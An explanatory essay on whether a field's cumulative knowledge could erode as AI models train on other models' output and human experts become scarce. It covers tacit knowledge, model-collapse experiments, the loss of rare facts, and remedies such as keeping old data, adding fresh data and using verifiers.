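# Could cumulative knowledge degrade when AI trains on AI and human experts become few?

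## What does a field's knowledge consist of, and how could it be lost?

Cumulative knowledge is knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to, so that people can do things no single person could have worked out alone. Medicine, engineering and mathematics all grow this way, but communities have also lost skills that their ancestors had. Large language models are AI models that learn to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it. They learn from what people write, but a growing part of their training text now comes from earlier AI models, and people increasingly ask them instead of finding things out themselves. Researchers in machine learning, anthropology, economics and sociology have each studied part of the question of whether these changes could cause a field's knowledge to decline.

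Suppose a small technical specialty deals with cracks in the steel of old pressure vessels. It has 200 sub-skills, such as polishing a specimen without hiding the cracks, reading a noisy ultrasound trace, or knowing which published formula fails above a certain temperature. About 300 experts work in it worldwide, meaning people who can do the field's hard work unaided, judge other people's work and train successors. None of them has all 200 sub-skills. If each expert has 40, each sub-skill has 60 holders on average, but they will not be spread evenly, and at least one sub-skill will depend on four or five people close to retirement.

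### Three stores

Part of the specialty's knowledge is in its records, which include papers, standards, test data, software and old inspection reports. Records outlive the people who wrote them and cost almost nothing to copy, but they are useful only to people who can interpret them. To use a paper on crack growth, for example, a reader has to be able to follow it and to know that the grade of steel it covers is no longer made.

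Living experts hold another part, some of which has never been written down. Collins (2001), a sociologist who studies how physicists learn from one another, defines tacit knowledge as abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. The classic case is the TEA laser, a gas laser from a laboratory in Quebec, which Collins described in *The TEA Set* (1974). Collins told Physics Today that everyone who tried to build one from written articles failed. Builders who had visited a working laboratory mounted a heavy capacitor on a frame close to the top electrode. Builders who had only a circuit diagram reasonably put it on the bench, which required a longer wire with too much inductance for the laser to work. No one succeeded by learning from a go-between who had never built one, either.

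The words "have not set out" in that definition include knowledge that could be written down. Some tacit knowledge stays unwritten only because nobody has noticed that it matters. That kind can move into records, as the secret of the lead has, and from there into AI models.

The newest store is the weights of those models, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training and that determine a model's answers. Anyone with the file can copy the weights exactly, as with a written record, and the model can apply what it has learned to a new case, as an expert would. But the weights are small next to the text used to train them. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, cites estimates that a model can memorise about 2 bits per weight, from work on artificial biographies and phone books, or about 3.6 bits, from work on random strings. At those rates,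 the largest model in the K2-Horizon family (discussed below), with 379 billion weights, would hold roughly 95 to 170 gigabytes. Its developers released 21.6 terabytes of training data, more than a hundred times as much. The real gap in information is narrower because text is repetitive, and both estimates come from artificial data, but the model still cannot retain everything. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) notes from earlier work that language models learn facts in proportion to how often they appear in the training data. Rare knowledge is therefore the most likely to be missing, such as the fact that a formula fails above a certain temperature, if only two conference papers mention it.

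### Four losses

The simplest way to lose knowledge is to lose the record of it. In *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved*, Eve (2024) searched a set of digital archives for 7.4 million works with a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers attach to articles). About 58 per cent were in at least one archive, and about 28 per cent seemed to be in none. Eve excluded the rest, mostly because they were too new, were not journal articles or had poor date information. The search covered only some archives and no university repositories, so the 28 per cent have no confirmed safe copy, but most are presumably still online. Even a safe copy needs upkeep because file formats go out of use, as Eve noted on an LSE (2024) blog.

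A record can also survive but be useless because nobody can find it or tell it apart from the errors around it. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. Before any lab work began, the team found that it could not get the underlying data for 68 per cent of the experiments, even after asking the original authors. Where a paper printed only a graph or a sample image, the team had to estimate the reported effect from the picture. The papers were all in leading journals and easy to find, but readers could not judge how far to believe them.

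Knowledge can also be lost when everyone believes the record but nobody can reproduce what it describes. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough for Errington and colleagues to design a repeat, so they had to ask the original authors for help. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments, and for 32 per cent they were no help at all or did not answer. The team eventually repeated 50. Missing materials and unwilling authors account for part of that shortfall, so it does not measure lost know-how alone. But the team at least had people to ask, which a field whose experts have died would not. The papers dated from 2010 to 2012 and the project began in 2013, when most of the people who had done the work were presumably still doing science.

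In physics, a Moscow group measured how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps ringing once it starts vibrating, and Western laboratories could not match the result for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. Part of the skill was finding a support that absorbs no energy. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge. Trust also played a part, because a laboratory that doubts a result gives up sooner.

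Last, a community may follow a procedure for decades without being able to correct or extend it. Inspectors of pressure vessels could go on following a good manual long after the last person who understood its safety limits had retired, and nothing would seem wrong until a new alloy came into use. The problem appears sooner in fields that change quickly. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) cites research that puts the median life of a clinical practice guideline at 5.8 years. By that figure, half the guidelines in a branch of medicine would be out of date in about six years if nobody could revise them, even if its archives were perfect and its practitioners able.

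### How AI models learn, and from what

Developers train a language model in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents these stages more openly than most companies do. Pretraining comes first and supplies most of the knowledge. Over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts the next token in a text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the right one more likely. A shorter stage does the same with more carefully chosen text. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a verifier scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. A verifier is anything outside the model that tests its output, such as a program's tests, a proof checker, an experiment or an expert. Pretraining can teach a model only what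 is in the text, but a good verifier can reward an answer that no text contained.

Training data are either fresh or synthetic. Fresh data bring in information from people or from the world, while synthetic data are the output of an AI model. Developers now make synthetic data on purpose and in bulk. K2-Horizon's pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens includes about 10 trillion synthetic ones, among them worked reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems. The team did not check most of it, arguing that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps and notation, so discarding it would do more harm than keeping the error. That is reasonable for teaching a model to reason, but less reassuring for teaching it a single number in a safety standard, where the few wrong tokens are the ones that matter. Commercial developers use synthetic data too. Anthropic's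 *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes synthetic text in a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens.

The two kinds are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The PleIAs team started with about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, some 80 million tokens, and used AI models to expand them into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and explanations. The wording is synthetic, but most of the facts came from people. Models trained on this corpus did well for their size but lagged on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. *It's All Training* attributes the lag to the narrow set of starting articles, since generating a thousand times more text did not make up for the facts they lacked.

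Synthetic text also gets into training data unintentionally. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector over almost half a million English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive and one of the sources of K2-Horizon's corpus. In July 2026 a tenth of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did over a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The share on .edu and .gov sites was only about 1 per cent, which could be detector error, since the detector also flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages in 2021. University and government pages may therefore still be almost entirely human work. Specialist literature probably contains more AI text. Nettasinghe and Zhao cite an estimate that authors used a language model to draft or polish 13.5 per cent of biomedical papers in 2024.

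AI text can become more common without errors becoming more common. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's share of newly published websites at roughly 35 per cent by mid-2025. According to the abstract, reprinted by FlowingData (2026), the range of meanings on the web narrowed as that share grew, but the study found no statistically significant drop in factual accuracy.

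### The chain

The worry about cumulative knowledge joins these facts into a chain:

1. AI models train on the output of earlier AI models.
2. People ask AI models instead of learning, and so learn less.
3. Fewer people become experts, and fewer experts write, check and teach.
4. The next AI models learn from a poorer source.

In the pressure-vessel specialty, young engineers might get good answers from an AI model about 180 of the 200 sub-skills and see little reason to spend ten years learning the trade. The last people who know the other 20 would then retire without apprentices. Later models would train on reports that engineers wrote with the help of earlier models, and those reports would never mention the 20. Any of these steps might not happen. For example, the engineers might learn faster with an AI tutor than without one, or the models might work out the missing sub-skills on their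 own.

Researchers in different disciplines study different parts of this question. Machine-learning researchers study what happens when models train on models, including model collapse, the degradation that can follow. Economists study the choice between asking AI and learning for oneself, most fully in a formal model (a set of equations) by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. In an earlier model, from Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), a community chooses between traditional methods and a cheaper AI-assisted process whose output leans toward the middle of what people know. With a 20 per cent discount on the AI-assisted process, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. That figure follows from Peterson's assumptions and is not a measurement of a real population. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how skills and customs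 pass between people, examine what a shortage of learners does to difficult skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's formal model ties a community's average skill to the number of people trying to learn. Sociologists of science such as Collins describe in detail what an apprentice gets from a master.

Few people have tried to connect these links. Le objects that the theory of model collapse treats fresh data as an archive to draw on at will, when the people who write that data now consult the models. Le also distinguishes two ways copying can go wrong. A copy may be a worse version of something still true, such as a garbled polishing method, or a faithful version of something no longer true, such as an outdated safety limit.

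Nettasinghe and Zhao describe the loop with five equations, which track the size of a shared archive, its quality, the skill of AI models, the skill of people, and how many questions people ask the models. When people write most of the archive and learn mainly from it, a modest amount of AI helps everyone. But when AI models write most of it and people learn mainly from the models, the archive's quality and both kinds of skill fall together. They call the archive's decline "quality dilution" and the decline in people's skill "human competence inversion". In their simulations, stricter screening of what enters the archive stopped the fall, even though people still relied on the models.

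They also fitted the equation for archive size to Wikipedia. From the 33 months before ChatGPT's release to the 33 months after, the coefficient for AI contributions rose from practically zero to 0.96, while the one for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the fit uses Wikipedia's page views as a proxy for questions put to AI models, and nobody checked which new pages an AI model had written. "AI contributions" here therefore means growth that tracks page views.

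The formula for the accuracy of an AI model's answers rests on a larger assumption. It multiplies the model's skill, a number below one, by the quality of the archive, so a model can never be more accurate than its sources and its contributions can only lower the archive's quality. This is reasonable for a model that only repeats what it has read, but not for one that can test its answers against a proof checker or an experiment.

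## What is lost when AI models train on other models' output?

A lineage of AI models can lose knowledge by chance alone, even if every sentence its models produce is true. Suppose only one statement in a corpus of 10,000 warns that a certain crack-growth formula fails above 400 °C. A perfect copyist makes a new corpus by drawing 10,000 statements at random from the old one, with repeats allowed. Each draw misses the warning with probability 0.9999, so all 10,000 miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In Le's general formula, a fact that makes up a share π of the text is absent from a sample of size n with probability (1 − π)ⁿ.

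Each later model trains only on its predecessor's output, so if the warning is missing from the new corpus, no later model can recover it. If the warning survives, it may appear once, twice or three times, and chance again determines how many copies the next model produces. The probability that it has disappeared rises to 53 per cent after two generations and 84 per cent after ten. Facts with more copies tend to last longer. One that starts with ten copies has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of vanishing in the first generation, but about an 18 per cent chance of vanishing within ten. With 100 copies, the risk over ten generations is negligible.

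Population geneticists call this neutral drift. A harmless gene variant can die out in a small herd because the few animals that carry it happen to have no offspring.

A fact's chance of surviving depends on how many copies of it exist, and a bigger corpus does not help if the fact is still in only two papers. Randomly copying the whole corpus once, at the same size, would drop such a fact with a probability of about 0.14. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate that random copying would take trillions of generations to reduce a corpus as large as the public web to a single repeated item. This is only partly reassuring, because many of the rarest facts would disappear in the first few generations.

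### Narrowing and wandering

Measurements degrade differently from single facts. Imagine that 100 steel samples crack at an average of 500 °C, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 °C. The simplest model of these data is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which needs only an average and a spread. A researcher could fit the curve, discard the measurements, draw 100 invented measurements from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat.

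The average of 100 draws is typically off by about 2 °C. The next generation starts from that mistaken average and adds another error, so the average wanders. After 70 generations it is typically around 17 °C from the truth. Meanwhile the spread shrinks. Each estimate of the variance (the standard deviation squared) is right on average, but the errors multiply from one generation to the next, and a 10 per cent gain followed by a 10 per cent loss leaves only 99 per cent. With 100 draws, a typical lineage loses about 1 per cent of its variance per generation and half of it in 70, which brings the standard deviation down to 14 °C. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that this kind of shrinkage is exponential in the number of generations.

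Narrowing and wandering are separate harms. Narrowing removes the unusual sample that cracks at 440 °C, the one a safety inspector most needs to know about. Wandering makes the answers wrong for ordinary samples too.

Published formulas can make this narrowing hard to see. Borji (2024), in *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)*, restates a formula in which the variance of a draw after n generations of M samples each is the original variance times (1 + n/M). This variance grows even though a typical lineage of models narrows, because the formula pools all the lineages that chance could have produced. The n/M term comes from the scatter of their averages.

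Researchers also disagree about whether the wandering or the narrowing matters more. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the wandering makes the expected squared distance between the original curve and the latest one grow without limit, while the narrowing can add only a bounded amount. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* attributes half of the total information loss to each. The two results use different measures, so both can be right.

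### The first language-model experiments

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the subject famous with a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and a version published in Nature in 2024. They started with OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million weights, pretrained by Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of passages, trained the next generation on those continuations, and so on. According to *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), which reanalysed the Nature results, Shumailov's team ran the chain five times for ten generations, both with none of the original data and with 10 per cent of it kept.

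The usual measure of such a model is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step of a real text, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues say that perplexity in the preprint rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. Later generations also produced text that the first model would never have written. In an example from the Nature paper, which Gizmodo retold, the subject of the text changed from churches to jackrabbits. Shumailov told Gizmodo that models first lose performance on "minority data" and later break down fully.

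Chance is only one cause of the loss. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list the three sources of error that Shumailov's team identified: a finite sample, a model that cannot represent the data exactly, and a training procedure that does not find the best version of the model. The method used to generate text can add to the loss. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), which follows the design of earlier collapse experiments, uses beam search. This method keeps only the few most probable continuations at each step, so rare wording has little chance of getting into the next training corpus, even if the model has learned it well.

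Any further training can change a model, so isolating the effect of synthetic text requires a control. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained for five generations on their own output with controls trained on the same amount of new real text. Training on synthetic text left the models worse at predicting real text than the controls. By the fifth generation, their perplexity on real text, which is higher when predictions are worse, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M (160 million weights) and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B (about two billion).

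### Counting the missing words

Perplexity does not show which knowledge a model has lost. Le therefore used models simple enough that their contents could be counted exactly. A word trigram model chooses each word mainly from a table of what has followed the previous two words. Le trained one on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, had it write a corpus of the same length, trained a new model on that corpus, and continued for 12 generations. Le also ran a second set of lineages starting from *Moby-Dick*. Le counted words as rare if they were outside the 1,000 most frequent.

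By the twelfth generation, the Darwin corpus had only 20 per cent as many of the rare words as the first Darwin corpus, and the equivalent figure for Melville was 18 per cent. Perplexity on Darwin's own prose had risen to 7.7 times its starting value. The last models wrote lines such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

Le then predicted the losses without a language model, by drawing 30,000 words at random in proportion to their counts in the previous corpus, as in the example of the 10,000 statements. This calculation has no adjustable parameters, yet it gave the same 20 and 18 per cent and was within three percentage points in every generation. The trigram models' bad grammar therefore hardly sped up the loss of words, which chance alone was enough to cause.

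Neural networks can do worse than chance at keeping rare words. Le also trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to write one letter at a time. After six generations, it kept only 4 per cent of its rare words. Most of the loss came in the first generation, because the model misspelled the words.

Le restarted each generation of OPT-125m from Meta's original weights and trained it on 4,000 short blocks of text. Each model wrote without a prompt, so no human text could enter that way. After ten generations, the lineage's perplexity on human text had risen from 47 to 102, but the corpus still had 59 per cent of its rare words, compared with the 33 per cent that neutral drift predicted. This is probably because pretraining had included those words. A word that dropped out of the corpus could come back from the weights, so the rule that lost words cannot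 return did not hold.

To test this explanation, Le used abstracts of computational-linguistics papers from 2023 to 2026, which OPT-125m could not have seen. In some lineages every model started from the original weights, while in others each model started from its predecessor's. All of them got 30 per cent fresh text per generation. Le compared the probability they gave to rare words in real abstracts with that given by a model trained only on fresh text. Converted from Le's logarithmic scale, the restarted lineages' probabilities were typically about 38 per cent lower, and this shortfall had levelled off. In the other lineages it was about 56 per cent and still growing. Each restart thus brought back what the original weights had learned, which the other lineages gradually lost.

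### Facts that change

To see how faithful copies go out of date, Le made up 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. The fresh text stated where they lived in sentences such as "X took the train back to Y." The 200 most prominent people appeared hundreds of times in each corpus, and the 1,000 least prominent about once. Le set the probability that each person moved to another city between generations, and counted an answer as outdated if it named a city where the person used to live.

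The results below are for lineages of OPT-125m with 30 per cent fresh text, averaged over generations six to ten.

| People who move, per generation | Restarted weights: right | Restarted weights: outdated | Inherited weights: right | Inherited weights: outdated | Fresh text only: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
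| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

When nobody moved, inheriting weights was a great advantage. Each generation added what it learned from new text to what it had inherited, and these lineages did better than a model trained on fresh text alone. But they also retained old addresses, so when 40 per cent of people moved each time, more than a fifth of their answers were out of date. With the abstracts, by contrast, inheriting weights made things worse. The abstracts kept adding new vocabulary but seldom made the old vocabulary false.

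Le describes both kinds of loss with one equation. Let q be the share of facts that a lineage has right, φ the chance that fresh data supply a fact, σ the chance that copied text passes it on, and u the chance that it changes between generations. Then the share in the next generation is

φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q

Suppose φ is 0.3 and σ is 0.8. If no facts change, the share of facts the lineage has right settles at 68 per cent, and the other 32 per cent are missing. If a fifth of the facts change each generation, that share settles at 54 per cent, and Le's companion equation puts outdated answers at another 14 per cent. The lineage has an answer for 68 per cent of facts in both cases, so checking only whether the model can answer would not reveal the outdated answers.

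Le estimated φ and σ from restarted lineages in which nobody moved, then used them to predict the results when people did move. For people mentioned a few times per corpus, the predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points for right answers and 1.5 for outdated ones. The method failed for the most prominent people because, when nobody moved, there were almost no lost facts about them to estimate from. It also described lineages with inherited weights poorly.

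### Eight meanings of "collapse"

"Model collapse" has referred to missing words, drifting averages and garbled prose. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, which fall into three families.

| Family | A lineage has collapsed if ... |
|---|---|
| Error on real data | error rises catastrophically |
| | error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone |
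| | error keeps rising without limit |
| Shape of the output | variety shrinks towards zero |
| | whole categories disappear or blur together |
| | rare examples disappear |
| | the models produce things that real data would never contain |
| Value of more data | error no longer falls with extra data at the rate expected from real data |

Researchers can agree on a result but disagree about whether it shows collapse, because they define collapse differently. In 2023 Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on photographs of faces, then repeatedly retrained it on those photographs plus its own pictures. The generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. They called this collapse because the error had gone up. In 2024 Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same result that adding synthetic data, instead of replacing the real data with it, had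 avoided collapse, because the error had levelled off.

The OPT-125m result in Shumailov's preprint is just as ambiguous. Perplexity levelled off, so the models did not collapse if collapse means unlimited error, but the later models produced text that the original would not have.

All eight definitions compare a lineage of models with a fixed body of real data, so Le's outdated addresses are hard to fit under any of them. A model that names someone's previous city has neither lost a rare example nor invented anything. Its answer would be marked correct if the test questions were as old as its knowledge.

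The loss of rare examples matters most for cumulative knowledge, and a test can easily miss it. In *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), standard validation scores stayed stable at first while the range of the model's predictions was already shrinking. Counting the examples in a rare category is also unreliable. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator on pictures of clothing for six rounds, adding noise to some of the synthetic images between rounds. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their proper share. The total stayed high because images of other items had drifted across the classifier's boundary and were counted as bags. Similarly, the number of papers on pressure-vessel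 cracks could hold steady while the best methods disappeared from them.

### From small models to frontier models

Le's largest model had 125 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest commercial systems. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested the open OLMo-2 models, which are closer to working systems, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each went through three rounds of training on a billion tokens of its own text. When the 7-billion model wrote without prompts, its average score on six tests fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and its score on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, fell from 29.0 to 26.0. Training on a billion tokens of ordinary training text improved the same model on every test. The losses from self-training were small, but the experiment covered only three rounds.

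It is unclear whether larger models degrade less. Gupte and colleagues' larger model degraded less than their smaller one, but the two came from different developers and differed in more than size. In Nakamura and colleagues' unprompted runs, the 13-billion-parameter model lost an average of 1.7 points, slightly more than the 1.3 lost by the 7-billion-parameter model. Xie and Hu report that larger models are more prone to amplify collapse. They also call collapse inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and generally irreversible. The arithmetic supports these claims only for a closed loop, since a developer who still has the original text can train a new model on it.

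The closed loop is the experiments' least realistic feature. Schaeffer and colleagues object that developers don't discard their web data after training a model. Developers add new text to the old, which changes the outcome a great deal. Le had a model generate text from a blank start to isolate the effect, but developers don't do this either. When they expand chosen articles, as the PleIAs team did, a fact that appears in only one article can end up in many synthetic passages.

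Pretrained weights may protect frontier models less than they protected OPT-125m. Schaeffer and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no frontier developer has started a new model from its predecessor's weights and optimiser state, the running record that guides training. A model trained from scratch inherits no knowledge from earlier weights, so its only protection is the old text in its corpus.

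Nearly all of these experiments also train a model on its own output, whereas the web mixes text from many models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, note that little work has examined this case. A fact lost in one lineage of models might survive in another. But models that learned from much the same web pages are likely to be weak on the same rare facts, so extra lineages may help less than one would expect from their number.

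The arithmetic of rare facts applies to models of any size, as long as they only copy. Generating more text reduces the risk that a fact is left out by chance, but it cannot restore a fact the model never learned. A model might still infer such a fact from others it knows, although Le's trigram models could not do this, and a random person's address cannot be inferred this way. An engineer's rule of thumb that follows from known physics is therefore less likely to be lost than an isolated measurement.

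Schaeffer and colleagues, who are among the sharpest critics of the claim that models will collapse, reach a similar view. They expect no catastrophic rise in overall error as long as real data stay in the training mix, but they expect rare data to be lost, though they say it is unclear how much and how quickly. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* argues that the threat is greatest for communities with few resources. If a language has only a few thousand web pages, a frontier model could lose much of what they record with little effect on its average score.

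## What stops the loss in AI models?

A lineage of models keeps its knowledge only if something outside it keeps supplying what copying loses. Le points out that every remedy known to work does this. Some bring back old human text, some add new text, and others use a verifier to reject wrong answers. These remedies protect different knowledge. For example, an old inspection report can put a forgotten warning back into the training data, but it contains nothing about a steel invented last year.

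### Keeping the old data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the closed loop of the early experiments, called "replace", with "accumulate", in which each new batch of synthetic data is added to all the data from earlier rounds. The paper calculates the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number, such as the temperature at which a steel cracks, from a weighted sum of measurements. The first model fits real data, then generates new results for the same measurements, with random noise added. The second model fits only the generated results under "replace", but fits the real and generated results together under "accumulate".

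If E is the first model's squared error, the error of the nth model is:

- replace: E × n
- accumulate: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the error is 10 times E under "replace" but only 1.55 times E under "accumulate". Under "accumulate", it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times E, however many generations follow, because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool. The tenth batch is only a tenth of the pool, so its noise shifts the fit a tenth as far as the first batch's did and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

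The team also trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. Replacing the original stories with synthetic ones made later models worse at every size, while adding synthetic stories to the originals left later models as good as the first or better. Models trained on an equally large corpus of purely synthetic stories still degraded, though more slowly, so corpus size alone did not explain the difference. But children's stories contain little rare knowledge. In a similar test with photographs of faces, accumulation preserved broad variation such as gender, but the later image generators no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

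In the simplest case, all the benefit comes from the original data. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) studied how well a learner can estimate an average if no real data arrive after the first round. If the learner pools all the data, the variance of its estimate climbs towards 1.64 times that of an estimate from the first batch alone. A developer who could recognise the original data would get a better estimate by ignoring the rest.

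A growing pool can also become too large to train on in full. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, tested a compromise in which data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. Performance declined slowly, without the explosive losses of "replace". If every generation adds as much text as the original corpus contained, the original makes up only a hundredth of the pool by the hundredth generation. A random sample might then miss the one warning about a crack-growth formula, but the warning would still be in the pool and a later sample could include it.

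Le's Darwin lineage that kept every past corpus necessarily still had all its rare words after 12 generations, because the first corpus stayed in the training data. But its perplexity on human text rose by about 30 per cent, so having a word in the training data does not guarantee that the model uses it well.

### Adding fresh data

Old data preserve what people had written by a certain date, and anything later has to come from fresh data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out how much is enough for a developer who cannot tell fresh data from synthetic. In each round a new batch arrives, partly from the world and partly from the latest model, and the developer fits a bell curve to everything in the pool. They proved that the curve converges on the truth if, and only if, the following quantity grows without limit when added up over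 all rounds:

(fresh share of the new batch) × (the new batch's share of the pool)

With equal batches, the second factor in round t is roughly proportional to 1/t. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so any constant fresh share is enough, even 1 per cent. The share can also shrink, if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/ln t, which is still about 11 per cent in round 10,000, is enough, but a share of 1/√t, which is down to 1 per cent by then, shrinks too fast.

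Convergence can take impossibly long, however. The table applies Turgeman and Tirer's formula for the error in the average.

| Synthetic share of each batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 1,000,000,000,000,000 times |

When less than half of the data are synthetic, they make the estimate somewhat worse but do not slow its rate of improvement as data accumulate. Above half, the loss of accuracy rises steeply. In one calculation, a pool of a million values was 90 per cent synthetic and contained about 100,000 real values, but its average was only about as accurate as the average of 100 real values. A perfect detector of synthetic data would therefore have made the estimate much more accurate, by allowing the real values to be averaged alone.

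Amin and colleagues found a similar threshold for classification, in which a model learns to sort examples into two groups. When more than half the new labels come from the previous model, choosing the rule that best fits all the data can stop producing better models, because wherever the previous model is wrong, its labels outnumber the correct ones. They proved that other algorithms can still learn the right rule from any mixture, but the proof doesn't account for how much computing this would take.

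Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This seems to contradict the results above, but they assume that synthetic data differ from real data by a fixed amount, which a larger sample does not remove. Turgeman and Tirer instead assume that the model, and therefore its output, improves each time it is trained on fresh data. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the subject. For example, a systematic error about an obscure steel could persist through many models if few new papers mention that steel.

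The bell curve is also an easy case. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, showed that models can avoid collapse under standard statistical assumptions even as the share of real data in the training pool approaches zero. They also constructed artificial examples that break those assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily quickly.

These theorems don't cover how many rare facts survive, but Le's experiments tracked rare words and found that the share of fresh text made a large difference. After 12 generations, the Darwin lineages had 49 per cent of their rare words with 10 per cent fresh text, 75 per cent with 30 per cent, and 86 per cent with half. In the 30 per cent case, the fresh text alone supplied only 40 per cent of the rare words, and the rest came from surviving copies of earlier fresh text. When Le made the source text change completely between generations,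 the fresh share needed to keep 80 per cent of the coverage of an all-fresh corpus rose from about 30 to about 45 per cent.

Fresh data can also reach a model indirectly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents a group of models as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that trains on its output. A model's error stays under control if every model it learns from can be traced back to a reliable source. In the paper's example, a model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does a model that learns from both it and a reliable source. A careful developer's model could therefore pick up errors from a careless developer's model through the web.

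### Checking the output

An imperfect verifier can still add useful information. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. About 82 per cent of the accepted answers will be right. A new model trained on them therefore has more accurate material than its predecessor could produce unaided.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how good a verifier has to be. Without a verifier, a model trained on 10 million synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, even though the new model had 50 times as much training data. They then selected examples using verifiers whose quality ranged from 0.5 (random choice) to 1 (perfect). The new model outperformed the original once verifier quality reached about 0.6.

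Repeated rounds are riskier because a verifier can make the same mistake every time. A checking program with an outdated safety limit will accept outdated answers and reject corrected ones in every generation. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses both the early gains and the long-run result of training with a biased verifier. Le summarises the result as a ceiling, since a verifier can raise a model only to the verifier's own level.

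A verifier can also be too strict. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) gave a regression model a perfect verifier that accepted any answer within a set distance of the truth. The influence of the original error shrank by a constant factor each round, as long as that distance was small compared with the random variation in the model's answers. The variation is essential because a model that gives nearly the same wrong answer every time produces almost nothing close enough to the truth for the verifier to accept. A stricter verifier also accepts fewer answers, so the model has less to learn from. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, making the verifier stricter at first reduced the error and then increased it.

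Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses the same principle. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. A successor trained to copy 1,000 of those attempts learns from about 990 failures and ten solutions, so it still succeeds about 1 per cent of the time at best. If a proof checker or a program's tests can identify the ten solutions, training can favour them, and the successor can succeed far more often than the original model.

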